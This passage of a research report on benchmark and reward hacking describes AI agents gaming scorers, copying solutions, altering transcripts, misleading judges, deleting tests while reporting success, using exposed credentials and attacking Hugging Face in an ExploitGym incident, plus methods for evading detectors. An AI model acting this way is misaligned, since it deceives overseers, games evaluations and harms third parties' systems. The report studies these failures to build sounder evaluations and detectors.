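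Software tests have the same weakness as rewards. Poolside, a company that builds coding models, found that one of its training runs had jumped 20 percent over a weekend on SWE-Bench Pro, to about 64 percent, which would have put it first on the leaderboard. Adams, Patankar and Martin (2026) explain in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* that the agent had found the original fixes in the copied project files. After Poolside removed them, agents looked for the fixes elsewhere. The code worked, as the tests showed, but the agents had copied it. Explicitly telling them not to copy solutions reduced the behaviour but did not end it.

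Adams and colleagues conclude that rewarding outcomes is not enough and that evaluators need to consider how an agent got its result. But if a verdict on the agent's method becomes part of the reward, training also optimises the model against that verdict. OpenAI reported in 2025 that penalising a model when a monitor finds cheating in its reasoning can teach it to keep cheating without mentioning it in its reasoning.

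### Does reward hacking spread to other behaviour?

In November 2025, Anthropic published a study in which models that learned to exploit their training rewards also behaved badly in unrelated tests, a result known as emergent misalignment. The researchers first taught the models about some reward hacks, either in the prompt or through invented documents added to their training data, and then trained them on coding tasks. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) describes the study and a reproduction of it with open models at the UK's AI Security Institute.

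The evidence concerns tests more than judges. In the reproduction, passing the programming tests earned four times as much reward as using the right format, and no judge was involved in the reward. The reproduction follows Anthropic's published design closely, so Anthropic's graders were probably also tests. A model trained on a judge's verdicts might learn something different, since persuading a judge differs from bypassing a test.

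The open models usually learned to hack, but the hacking did not consistently spread to other behaviour. When the prompt described the hacks and told the models not to use them, all four models still learned them under most settings. When the models knew about the hacks only from invented documents, the two Olmo models learned to hack and the two GPT-OSS models did not. One Olmo model gave misaligned responses 12.8 percent of the time on average across six tests. Most of that came from one test of whether it would frame a colleague, where the rate was 65 percent. The other five tests averaged between 2 and 3 percent.

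*Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports a milder result, in which the model learned hacks suited to particular contexts and sometimes found new ones in unfamiliar environments, but did not become broadly misaligned. This still matters for benchmarks, because a model that learned to exploit one scorer in training may try to exploit another during evaluation.

### When does an imperfect judge still lead to real improvement?

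Optimisation against a flawed judge can make a system better, as the retry example showed. For training, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive a condition. Suppose a pass earns a reward of 1 and a fail earns 0. A correct answer then earns Se on average, and an incorrect one earns 1 − Sp. The difference is

J = Se + Sp − 1

which is also the factor by which a judge shrinks the gaps between agents. The training method they study compares each answer with others to the same question and makes the above-average ones more likely. If p is the share of incorrect answers, it changes at the rate

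dp/dt = −η (J/σ) p²(1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate and σ is the spread of the rewards. When J is positive, incorrect answers become rarer, and the judge's errors only slow the learning. When J is zero, training has no direction. When it is negative, the model gets worse. Rad and colleagues added artificial errors to the rewards of a small model learning to write Python, and its accuracy switched from improving to deteriorating at about J = 0, as predicted. The equation also implies that training cannot help on a question the model never answers correctly, because there are no successes to reward.

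GPT-4o-mini judged far better than chance in the experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues, so by this condition alone we would expect steady improvement. But the equation assumes that all incorrect answers are equally likely to pass, which need not be true of real judges. Suppose a judge passes 95 percent of successes, 8 percent of ordinary failures and every failure that comes with a fabricated progress report. If 2 percent of failures have such a report, the overall false pass rate is about 10 percent and J is a high 0.85. Yet failures with fabricated reports pass slightly more often than real successes. At first, successes and fabrications both displace ordinary failures, so the true success rate rises. Once few ordinary failures remain, fabrications slowly displace successes and the true success rate falls, even though the average reward keeps rising.

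So real improvement requires more than good average accuracy. Each kind of failure the system can produce should also pass less often than a success does. Stronger judges come closer to this, which probably explains why GPT-OSS-120B gave steady gains. A judge's weakness does no harm if the system never finds it, and *Checking the Checkers* notes that exploitation depends on how easily training can discover the weakness. Accuracy on a fixed test is an imperfect guide to choosing a judge. *Checking the Checkers* cites a checklist judge that was less accurate than specialised scoring models on a standard test but trained better models.

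*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses estimates of the scorer's error rates to adjust either the rewards or the training updates. Both adjustments improved training with artificial and real errors. Like the correction for benchmark scores, they should work best when the scorer's error rates are the same across agents and kinds of failure.

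Stopping in time also helps, though even the model trained with GPT-4o-mini kept three-quarters of its peak gain on HealthBench. The training judge's score can't be used to decide when to stop, because in all four main runs by Mahmoud and colleagues it was highest at or just before the end of training. They found a useful signal in the model's own probabilities, which they used to measure how closely its ordinary answers resembled those it gave when shown the rubric. In every run, this resemblance peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the three stronger judges' score.

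## How do agents behave when they expect a judge to read their work?

Retrying, tuning and training all respond to verdicts a judge has already given, but an agent can also respond to a verdict it only expects. If it knows or guesses how a benchmark grades runs, it can plan its work with the judge in mind from the start, even if no judge is running.

OpenAI's agents did this on a large scale in July 2026, while attempting ExploitGym. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found during six days at OpenAI. OpenAI published its own technical report on the same day, 26 August.

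### A shortcut that seemed unusable

On 7 July, OpenAI began running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym. Some used GPT-5.6 Sol, and others used an unusually persistent research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. Each agent was supposed to work alone. The prompt again allowed agents to use only the flaw specified in the task, which made some tasks infeasible.

Agents with such tasks looked for other ways to pass. One had concluded that its task was infeasible because the program never used the flawed code's output. It had noticed that it could leave messages for other agents in a shared service for installing software, and on the evening of 8 July it posted a request for ideas there. More than 50 agents joined within a few hours. In the first hour, one suggested that they could work out how the benchmark generated its secrets, and another later confirmed that this worked by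 comparing a computed secret with a real one. Any agent that read the messages could then get the secret for its own task without attacking anything.

According to METR, OpenAI's scorer checked only the secret, so submitting the computed secret would have earned a pass on any task, including the infeasible ones. The agents did not know this. They had read the ExploitGym paper, in which a judge must confirm that the agent used the specified flaw, and they described the scorer to each other as "STRICT_CAUSAL", but OpenAI had not switched that judge on.

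By the end of 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them had joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and had broken into parts of its production systems. Many agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, probably because something external ended their runs. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day.

### What the expected verdict changed

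Many of these agents tried not to see the secret answer, although a cheat would normally want it as soon as possible. They believed the judge would look for the first place the secret appeared in the transcript, and they called an agent that had already seen its secret "poisoned". Some warned newcomers not to look. METR searched the transcripts for agents planning to disguise their reasoning, but instead found many reasoning about how to avoid the secret.

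This behaviour makes sense for an agent that is only trying to pass. Suppose it thinks a judge is 95 percent likely to read the run. If it submits the computed secret, it passes only if there is no judge, which gives it a 5 percent chance, while an honest report of failure gives it none. Its best plan is to keep looking for a route the judge would accept, and to compute the secret and submit it at the end if it finds none. Expecting a judge would then delay the simplest cheat but not prevent it.

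One agent reasoned roughly this way near the end of its run. It was more than 90 percent confident in the method for computing the secret, and it dropped a riskier plan to interfere with the grading, partly because that plan would not satisfy a strict judge anyway. METR did not examine in detail what agents finally submitted, and many runs ended before the agents could choose, so we don't know how many false passes expecting a judge prevented.

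Expecting a verdict also changed what the agents worked on together. In the first hours, they mostly helped each other find valid solutions. By 10 July, most of their messages were about how to make an illegitimate pass look legitimate or trick the scorer. Some agents altered records of their own runs. METR found small alterations in the transcripts it received, but OpenAI reports that no attempt it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors read.

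Agents that thought they were already disqualified had less to lose. Other agents recruited some of them for experiments that could crash the recruits' runs, arguing that the recruits had no score left to protect. Several of those runs did crash or end early. Disqualification can therefore remove the incentive that the penalty was meant to create if the agent regards it as final.

The agents expected the judge to read their actions but apparently not their reasoning. They stated explicitly in their reasoning what they were doing, and METR found no attempt to disguise it. The investigators are unsure why, but suggest that models may have learned not to worry about graders reading their chain of thought, since OpenAI tries not to train on it. The agents aimed their deception almost entirely at automated checks, and both reports found little sign that they tried to mislead human reviewers.

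### Why did the agents attack Hugging Face?

METR says the attack grew out of the work on the scorer. Agents hoped to find records of other ExploitGym runs on Hugging Face that would show how the grading worked. To test this, METR had a model read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, on the morning of 11 July, and tag every motive in their reasoning.

| Motive | Agents tagged, out of 100 |
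|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or other agents' runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The model assigned nearly four motives per agent, so the figure of 97 means only that almost every agent showed some interest in the scorer. When the model had to choose a main motive, it chose the scorer for about 60 percent of the agents and solutions or other agents' runs for about 30 percent. These two motives are hard to separate, because an agent might want another agent's run to copy its solution or to learn how the scorer treated it. Moving 15 of the 100 agents from the first group to the second would make the two groups equal.

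OpenAI puts more weight on the search for solutions. Its report describes the agents as trying to cheat by finding answers online and classes this as reward hacking. The start of the attack fits either account. The agent that prompted the search for Hugging Face credentials wanted a restricted dataset of another model's runs on CyberGym, a benchmark with many of the same tasks. Those runs might have contained solutions, clues about grading, or both.

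A classifier, GPT-5.6 Sol, assigned the tags, and METR did not have time to check them carefully. The same model powered about 5 percent of the agents in the incident, and METR found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code to a private Hugging Face project under a harmless description, and the summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second reviewing agent replied that the first may have overstated the problem, because other agents had approved the submission. Judges that rely on an agent's narrative make the same kind of mistake.

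The 100 agents were also not independent cases, because they were reading the same messages. A single persuasive claim about the scorer could have given them all the same motive.

### Infeasible tasks as a cause of gaming

OpenAI asked METR to consider whether ExploitGym itself had contributed to the behaviour. METR's answer is that it did, through several steps:

1. An agent that gets one of the infeasible tasks, which the designers put at 30 to 40 percent of the total, has a reason to search widely for ways to cheat.
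2. The tasks involve flaws in existing software, so agents often think of downloading other versions or looking for instructions online. This led them to the software installation service, where they found each other's messages.
3. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents at once, some with enough budget to run for days, so those on the channel could organise long projects.
4. Having read the paper, the agents expected a judge to read their transcripts, which gave them an interest in manipulating those transcripts.

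So METR names the expected judge as a cause only in the last step. Infeasible tasks come first, and OpenAI's data support giving them a large role. For 198 of the 898 tasks (22 percent), no model has produced a correct answer in many attempts, yet 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the channel were among those 198. If OpenAI counted each task once, agents discussed at most about 213 tasks, including at most about 15 of the 700 that some model had solved. That is at most about 2 percent of the solved tasks, compared with possibly all of the unsolved ones.

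Some of the 198 unsolved tasks may be feasible but very hard. Conversely, a model may have obtained the secret on an infeasible task by exploiting a different flaw, and without a method verdict that task would count as solved. This may be one reason OpenAI's figure is lower than the designers' estimate.

Time could also explain part of the concentration. An agent that solves its task can stop, whereas one with an infeasible task keeps working and has longer to discover the channel. OpenAI found that its models rarely gave up on ExploitGym tasks and turned to more out-of-bounds methods as they continued. Agents running at higher reasoning effort, which allowed them more reasoning text, were more likely to join the channel.

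Infeasible tasks, some of them accidental, had caused similar trouble during training. In May, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using linked files, but it had no internet access to open them and tried to break through the restriction. A few days later, another agent needed a missing file of protein data and left a note asking other agents to upload it. A third agent, which needed the same file, searched Hugging Face using someone else's exposed credentials.

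Training can also reward this behaviour. In one task, an agent had to publish a post with a particular "updated" time, but its tools couldn't set it. The agent gained control of the underlying system, changed the time and received the reward. Rewarding an agent on an infeasible task reinforces the workaround it used. OpenAI's later review found that probing of this kind increased over one of the training runs behind the research model. By July, the model may have learned that apparently impossible tasks usually have a workaround.

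### Was the expected judge a cause?

The best evidence that the expected judge affected the agents' behavior is the timing, which doesn't depend on a model's tags. The agents had a way to compute the secrets from the first night, but they kept working for days. An agent that expected the scorer to check only the secret could have submitted the computed one and stopped. Uncertainty about the computed secrets may also have kept them working, since they couldn't be sure that OpenAI had left the benchmark's default settings unchanged, but their messages mostly concern the judge.

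Even so, the evidence has no comparison group. METR's roughly 1,300 transcripts came from agents that had used the channel or shown signs of taking part in the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands, and many of the others may also have expected a judge and simply reported failure. The incident also had several possible causes at once:

- **Infeasible tasks.** Agents that could solve their tasks had little reason to cheat.
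- **The model.** About 95 percent of the agents involved in the attack used the persistent research model, whose training had sometimes rewarded cheating and probing.
- **The shared channel.** Of 533 agents that had been active there for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 percent joined in. One gave as its reasons "task impossible, peers doing it", although it had recognised that the attack was outside the scope of its task.

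OpenAI attributes the incident to a combination of impossible tasks, persistence over long runs and messages from other agents. In its account of reward hacking, OpenAI also describes attempts to convince the evaluator that the agent had not cheated, but it does not list the expectation of a judge as a main cause.

In the May training cases, agents left notes for each other, tried to reach the internet and used exposed credentials because files were missing. OpenAI's account of those cases mentions no expected judge, so agents can probably break out of bounds without one. After the incident, OpenAI tested how often a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym runs, and found that using the software and system prompt from its public products could reduce the rate more than a hundredfold. If the tasks and the published description of the judge stayed the same, then neither infeasible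 tasks nor an expected judge is enough to produce the behaviour. These results are preliminary, and the test may have used a different model because OpenAI had restricted access to the research model after the incident.

Most plausibly, the infeasible tasks led the agents to look for shortcuts, the model's persistence kept them looking, and the shared channel spread the search. Because they expected a judge, the agents then directed much of their effort towards the scorer and towards looking legitimate. A proper test would put isolated agents on the same infeasible tasks and tell only half of them that a judge would read their transcripts. METR could not run this test on the research model because OpenAI gave it no access to the model itself.

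OpenAI also set the dates METR could examine, supplied the data and could redact the report. It allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' chains of thought, so METR paraphrased others. METR says that, except where it notes otherwise, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. To check how complete its data were, METR tried to trace 100 randomly chosen messages to their authors, and it found the likely author of 99 among its transcripts. METR's remit did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, so almost all the evidence on that explanation comes from OpenAI's investigation of itself.

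### How often do models reason about graders?

Agents showed interest in graders before the July incident. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) compares versions of models descended from OpenAI's o3 from early and late in reinforcement learning. In five tests of reward-seeking, which included 507 samples from each version with command-line access, the models searched for traces of the grader in roughly a quarter to a third of cases, the later version more often. The models also reasoned more often about the test or its grading as training progressed. However, the newer GPT-5.5 reasoned this way less often than the late version of the o3 line.

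These rates come from tests built to reveal reward-seeking, and a model graded the transcripts, so they don't show how often agents search for graders in ordinary work. But they suggest that training can produce a general interest in the scorer. The July agents may already have had that interest, in addition to whatever they learned from the ExploitGym paper.

Counting what models write about graders also misses reasoning that they leave out. Anthropic looked for such reasoning in Claude Mythos Preview with a tool that translates a model's internal activations into text descriptions. The model's April 2026 system card, which covers its capability and safety tests, reports two cases from training in which these descriptions mentioned a grader and the model's own text did not.

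In one case, the instructions prohibited macros, small programs that automate steps. Mythos Preview used macros anyway and added an unused variable to its script to declare that it had used none. The descriptions at that point included "trick to obscure intent from code-checking heuristics". In the other case, the model had to fix five failing software tests without changing any test files. Its fix broke another test, so it deleted that test's file and reported success without mentioning the deletion. The descriptions mentioned a grader on about 10 percent of the transcript's tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes.

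Anthropic calls the phenomenon rare and did not test whether this hidden reasoning affected the model's behaviour. The descriptions are also one tool's interpretation. A second method, which breaks activations into recognisable features, found a feature related to knowingly breaking rules but none specific to graders. Anthropic suspects the method was too limited to find one.

By June, Anthropic was measuring this more systematically. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 describes the rates at which the model reasons about being graded as "significant, and not always verbalized". Grader awareness increased during training, varied between types of coding task and was lower in settings that resembled ordinary use. When Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representation of graders, its communication in coding tasks changed. This is better evidence of cause and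 effect than the two Mythos Preview cases, because the researchers changed the awareness directly. If models think about graders more during training and testing than in ordinary use, a benchmark may also measure habits that users rarely see.

Expecting scrutiny does not always make behaviour worse. In the April work, Anthropic suppressed Mythos Preview's internal signs of recognising that it was in a test. Misaligned behaviour increased moderately, mostly because the model cooperated more with people trying to misuse it. Suppressing random directions in its activations had smaller or statistically insignificant effects. Anthropic ran these experiments on an early version of the model. Even with the suppression, that version behaved better than Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did without any intervention.

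Expecting a test made this model behave somewhat better, whereas expecting a judge seems to have encouraged the ExploitGym agents to disguise their cheating. One likely reason is that a model can do well on a suspected test by refusing a harmful request, but an agent with an infeasible task can pass only by convincingly faking success.

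## Can a second classifier catch passes that were not earned?

In the July runs, OpenAI's scorer would have passed any agent that submitted a computed secret. A common remedy is to keep the original scorer and add a detector, a second classifier that flags passing runs that look like cheating, as Terminal-Bench does with its agent judge. The detector has a narrower job than judging success, because the original scorer has already checked that the result is right. But most passing runs are honest, so even a small error rate on honest runs produces many false alarms.

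### Most flags can be wrong

Suppose the original scorer has passed 1,000 runs, and the agent cheated in 20 of them. A second classifier catches 90 percent of the cheating runs and wrongly flags 5 percent of the honest ones. It flags 18 cheating runs and 49 of the 980 honest runs, so only about 27 percent of its 67 flags are correct.

If the evaluator automatically fails every flagged run, 933 passes remain, two of them unearned. Suppose the agent made 2,000 attempts. Its score was 50 percent before the detector ran, and the correct score was 49 percent. After the automatic fails, its score is 46.65 percent, which is further from the correct score because the detector removed 49 earned passes along with 18 of the 20 unearned ones.

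The same detector does much better when cheating is common:

| Cheating runs among 1,000 passes | Cheating runs flagged | Honest runs flagged | Share of flags that are correct | Honest passes | Passes left after automatic fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | 49 | 27% | 980 | 933 |
| 100 | 90 | 45 | 67% | 900 | 865 |
| 200 | 180 | 40 | 82% | 800 | 780 |

Let c be the share of passing runs in which the agent cheated, d the share of those that the detector catches, and f the share of honest runs that it flags. Without the detector, the number of passes is too high by a share c. With automatic fails, it is off by c(1 − d) − (1 − c)f, which is smaller in size than c only if

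f < c(2 − d) / (1 − c)

With d at 0.90 and f at 0.05, cheating has to exceed about 4.3 percent of passes before automatic fails improve the score.

Comparisons between agents suffer less, provided that the detector, like any judge, has the same error rates for every agent.

Sending the flagged runs to people avoids most of this damage. Reviewers read only the 67 flagged runs, instead of all 1,000, and restore the 49 that were honest. That leaves 982 passes, two of them unearned. METR handles suspicious runs in roughly this way, and its figures show why it needs the reviewers. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) reports that METR found cheating in 18 of 789 runs by GPT-5, and that its detector missed 16.7 percent of the cheating runs and flagged 4.6 percent of the honest ones. Those rates imply about 50 flags, of which 15 were correct.

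### Three detectors on short programs

Gabor and colleagues built EvilGenie to make cheating easy, then compared ways of catching it. They took 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems. For each problem, the agent gets ten minutes in a folder that holds the problem statement, a solution file, a set of test cases and a script that runs them. The agent can read and change all four files, so it can write the expected outputs into its solution or alter the tests.

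Nine of the problems are ambiguous: their tests reject some correct answers or contradict the problem statement. One asks for any pair of numbers with a certain property. For the input 1, an enormous number of pairs qualify, but the tests accept only the pair 20250126 and 1. An agent is very unlikely to pass such a test without copying the answer.

The study counts hard-coded answers and altered tests as reward hacking, but puts heuristic solutions in a separate category. One heuristic solution solved small inputs properly and printed 0 for all large ones, on the guess that most large test cases had the answer 0. The table shows the results for three commercial coding agents.

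| Agent and model | Solved honestly, 145 clear problems | Cheated, clear problems | Heuristic solution, clear problems | Cheated, 9 ambiguous problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5 | 77.2% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 44% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4 | 42.1% | 2.1% | 20.7% | 33% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.6% | 0.7% | 0% | 22% |

The last column covers only four, three and two runs, but the gap between clear and ambiguous problems is large for every agent, which fits the role of infeasible tasks in the July incident. Counting heuristics as cheating would raise Claude Code's rate on clear problems from 2 to 23 percent.

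Gabor and colleagues also ran seven models in the same agent set-up. Claude Sonnet 3.7 stood out for cheating on clear problems, while o4-mini and GPT-5 cheated most on ambiguous ones. Among Anthropic's reasoning models, the cheating rate fell with each release, but the researchers caution that newer models may still cheat on harder tasks than these.

They compared three kinds of detector:

- **Held-out tests.** The researchers hid 30 percent of each problem's test cases, up to ten, without telling the agent. A solution that passes the visible tests but fails a hidden one is suspect.
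- **Edited test files.** A program flags any run in which the agent changed or deleted the test cases or the script.
- **Model judges.** A language model reads the problem statement and the final solution, but not the test cases, and labels the solution as cheating, heuristic or legitimate.

A person then read every run that any detector had flagged as possible cheating, and some that GPT-5 had called heuristic. The next table covers the 308 runs by Codex and Claude Code, for which the study reports how each judge did. The counts are sums of the study's published results.

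| Detector | Runs flagged | Cheating runs among them | Cheating runs missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out tests | 12 | 6 | 5 |
| Edited test files | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| Judge, GPT-5 | 12 | 9 | 2 |
| Judge, GPT-4.1 | 11 | 9 | 2 |
| Judge, Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 9 | 8 | 3 |
| Judge, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7 | 5 | 6 |

Held-out tests did worse than every judge except the oldest. Three of their six other flags were on heuristic solutions, which an evaluator might want to know about, but the other three were on honest programs that were too slow or mishandled one unusual input. The tests also missed cheating in runs that passed them and in runs that had already failed the visible tests. The misses in failed runs don't affect the score, since those runs earn nothing.

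Only Gemini CLI changed the test files. In five runs it deleted them after passing the tests, apparently as a habit of cleaning up. In a sixth it edited the script to remove the time limit, but its solution was also correct under the original script. So the one case of reward hacking this detector found did not affect the result.

Both of GPT-5's misses were on ambiguous problems with an incorrect test case. The agent had added code to satisfy the incorrect test, and a judge without access to the test classified that code as an honest mistake. On the clear problems, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 made no errors, and GPT-5 made one false alarm.

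The evidence that judges raise few false alarms is good. They made no errors on 286 honest runs, so the 3/n rule puts their false alarm rate at no more than about 1 percent. At that rate, the detector in the opening example would flag 28 runs, 18 of them correctly. The evidence that judges catch nearly all cheating is much weaker. The study reports 12 cheating runs, although its results by agent and its judges' totals both add up to 11, and only four of the cheating runs were on clear problems. A judge that catches four out of four could still miss up to half of all cheating. The reviewers also read few of the runs that no detector had flagged, so cheating that escaped all the detectors would mostly have counted as honest work.

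### Longer tasks and plausible excuses

To measure how much cheating a detector misses, evaluators need runs they know are dishonest. *ImpossibleBench* produced these in bulk by altering the tests of existing coding benchmarks to contradict the task descriptions. It told the agents to follow the description and not to modify the tests, so any run that passes must have broken the instructions. Two judges, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, then read the passing runs.

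On short LiveCodeBench problems, the judges caught 86 to 89 percent of the cheating. On SWE-bench, where an agent changes several files in a large project, Sonnet 4 caught 42 to 50 percent and Opus 4 caught 57 to 65 percent. These figures come from 2,371 passing runs for SWE-bench and 193 for LiveCodeBench, far more than the 11 in EvilGenie. In the opening example, a detector that caught half the cheating would flag 10 cheating runs and the same 49 honest ones. Only 17 percent of its flags would be correct, and 10 unearned passes would remain.

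One of the missed runs shows why long tasks are harder. The agent had to stop Django, a web framework, from using two outdated names for its database settings. The altered test required one of the outdated names to take priority when both the old and new names were present. The agent first wrote the correct fix, but when the test failed, it reversed the priority and said this preserved backward compatibility. Opus 4 accepted the explanation, which is a normal reason for such a choice in real software. To catch the run, it would have had to work out that the code now did the opposite of what the task description asked. The researchers could not tell whether the agent had invented an excuse or misunderstood the task.

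Both judges date from 2025, and stronger models would probably miss less. But agents have also improved, and tasks in current benchmarks are longer than a SWE-bench fix.

### When the agent sets out to fool the detector

The agents in those two studies were trying to pass tests, and nobody had told them that a detector would check their work. *Singularity-Bench* (Zhou, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors against deliberate deception. In each of its six tasks, an agent spends 4 to 12 hours building a system used in AI development, such as one for training a language model or serving one to users. The scorer then compares the agent's system with a mature one built by people. To do this, the scorer has to run code that the agent wrote, which gives a dishonest agent many more opportunities to cheat than a contest problem does.

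The researchers first asked three models to study the benchmark and write plans for gaining an unfair advantage. They then instructed another model, MiniMax M3.1 Flash, to carry out the plans through the normal evaluation procedure. With Harbor, a widely used evaluation framework, and no judge, some of the attacks succeeded on every task. The researchers next added a judge that inspected every file the agent submitted, working through a fixed checklist. They again report successful attacks on all six tasks, and sort the weaknesses that remained into three kinds:

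- **Concealment.** The agent could change the logs that the judge relied on, so it removed the evidence of what it had done.
- **Interference with the judge.** Code that the agent had submitted ran during scoring, where it could alter the judge's instructions or bypass the judge.
- **Misleading explanations.** The agent hid nothing and left the judge alone, but placed an innocent explanation in files that the judge had to read, and the judge adopted it.

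The first two faults are in the setup around the judge, and a more accurate judge would not have fixed them. The third is the judge's own error. It resembles the Django case and the fabricated progress reports in *Gaming the Judge*, except that here the judge had access to the files.

Zhou and colleagues then built Breakwater, an extension of Harbor with five safeguards. One is an external log of the agent's actions and reasoning that the agent cannot read or change, and another keeps the agent's code away from the judge. Breakwater caught every attack they list, including the ones that relied on misleading explanations. This is encouraging, but the attacks came from plans that had beaten the weaker set-ups. A harder test would have models that know how Breakwater works write new plans to beat it.

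Instructed attacks show what agents can do, but not how often they do it without instruction. Zhou and colleagues mention one uninstructed case, in which an agent broke the rules during an informal run by testing its work on models outside the permitted set. They obtained their main result, that Opus 5.5 matched or beat the human-built system on all six tasks, with Breakwater in place.

An agent may also come to evade a detector without any instruction or plan if developers tune it on the filtered score, as happened when OpenAI penalised a model for cheating that a monitor found in its reasoning. Suppose that in the opening example the 18 cheating runs that the detector caught were obvious and the two that it missed were disguised. If tuning eliminated the obvious cheating but disguised cheating grew to 30 runs, the detector would flag about 49 runs, all honest, instead of 67. The drop in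 flags would look like better behaviour, even though the unearned passes that survived the filter had risen from 2 to 30.

### Looking for the loopholes before any agent runs

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, argue that evaluators rely too much on detectors and should search the benchmark itself for ways to cheat. They reviewed past incidents of reward hacking and sorted the underlying faults into eight classes:

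1. poor isolation between the agent and the scorer
2. answers within the agent's reach
3. scorers that execute content supplied by the agent
4. judges that can mistake the agent's text for instructions
5. loose text matching
6. gaps in the scoring logic
7. trust in results that the agent could have produced itself
8. unnecessary permissions

Their tool, BenchJack, uses a coding agent to audit a benchmark in three stages. It first maps how the scorer works and where it handles material that the agent under test controls. It then checks the code for each class of fault, with the help of ordinary security scanners. Finally, it writes a cheating strategy and runs it to see what it scores without doing any of the tasks. The strategy must use the benchmark's official procedure, leave the scorer alone until the run starts and rely only on information and actions available to the agent under test.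 A high score under these rules proves that a suspected fault is real.

Wang and colleagues audited ten benchmarks with BenchJack, which reported 219 flaws. Its strategies passed about 90 percent of the tasks or more on nine of the benchmarks. Only the fourth class of flaw involves a judge. Flaws in that class were among the less severe, and none was the main way to exploit any benchmark. This is weak evidence that judges are safe, because the study lists only one of the ten benchmarks, WebArena, as using a judge in its main scoring method.

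The researchers then had a second coding agent repair each benchmark. They measured the share of tasks on which BenchJack could still cheat, not how many of the 219 flaws the agent fixed. The original strategy almost always stopped working, but a fresh audit of the repaired benchmark often found another that worked.

| Benchmark | Tasks open to cheating at first | After one repair and a new audit |
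|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 100% | 6% |
| OSWorld | 100% | 8% |
| AgentBench | 33% | 15% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 100% | 23% |
| NetArena | 99% | 69% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 100% | 80% |
| SkillsBench | 90% | 90% |
| Terminal-Bench | 100% | 95% |
| MLE-bench | 99% | 99% |
| FrontierSWE | 100% | 100% |

On the first four, two further rounds of repair brought the share below 10 percent, and to zero on WebArena and OSWorld. The auditor and the repairer both used the same coding agent, Claude Code, so a different attacker might succeed where this auditor found nothing more. The other six mostly have designs that small repairs cannot fix, such as running the scorer in an environment that the agent controls.

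Wang and colleagues argue that a detector works only after an agent has cheated, costs money on every run, and gives no systematic view of what else could go wrong. They also call detectors "gullible and unreliable", citing research in which models left their real reasons out of their reasoning and some failures became visible only when researchers compared many runs. BenchJack did not test a detector, so that claim depends on the cited work. The results on SWE-bench tasks and the deliberate attacks on Singularity-Bench support it, but the results from EvilGenie's judges do not, at least for short programs where the judge can see everything that matters.

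An audit can show that cheating was possible on a task, but finding out whether a particular agent cheated requires reading its run. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that models might find some of BenchJack's strategies hard to devise. An evaluator who failed every pass on a task open to cheating would have thrown out nearly all honest work on Terminal-Bench, both before and after the repair. Until someone moves Terminal-Bench's scorer out of the agent's reach, the credibility of its scores depends on the agent judge that reads the passing runs and on the people who check what that judge flags.

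## Which design choices limit the distortion?

Evaluators can make many repairs besides moving the scorer out of an agent's reach, and each reduces a different distortion and has its own drawbacks. Zhu and colleagues collected many of these repairs in the Agentic Benchmark Checklist (July 2025), drawing on earlier reports of faults, a survey of 17 benchmarks and their own experience of building them. Ten items concern task validity, for example whether each task has a proven solution. The items on outcome validity depend on the kind of scorer. A benchmark with a judge needs evidence of the judge's accuracy, consistency and agreement with people, and a design that resists manipulation. Thirteen more items concern what the builders report.

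Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven in outcome validity, and all ten fell short on reporting. They also measured how some of these flaws affected scores.

| Benchmark | Fault | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lancer | Agents could replace the benchmark's own tests | 100 percent possible without solving any task |
| KernelBench | The tests covered too few kinds of input | about 31 points too high |
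| OSWorld, browser tasks | Websites had changed, which broke 13 of 46 tasks | 28 points too low for one agent |
| WebArena | The judge accepted empty replies on tasks with no answer, and a text check ignored irrelevant extras | 1.4 to 5.2 points too high |

The judge did the least damage here, although WebArena was the only one of the ten benchmarks with a judge. The checklist gives one point per item, so a fault that made SWE-Lancer's results meaningless barely lowered its score. The checklist also sets no minimum accuracy for a judge.

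*Automating ML for Science* (2026) describes an evaluation in which agents try to improve on published machine-learning results. The evaluation keeps the test data away from the agent, has a separate agent compute the score with standard code, and uses an auditing agent that was validated against human judgement. The paper identifies the lack of a human baseline as the evaluation's main gap.

### Fixed rules first, then a judge

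Evaluators who leave all scoring to a judge also accept its inconsistency. *Who Grades the Graders?* (Shi, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes how Scale AI builds scorers for office tasks such as spreadsheets and financial memos. Scale AI sells data and evaluations to AI developers, so this is a company's account of its own method. Professionals first write a rubric. The company then writes code for every item that a fixed check can decide accurately, and leaves the rest to a judge whose inputs a human expert has verified.

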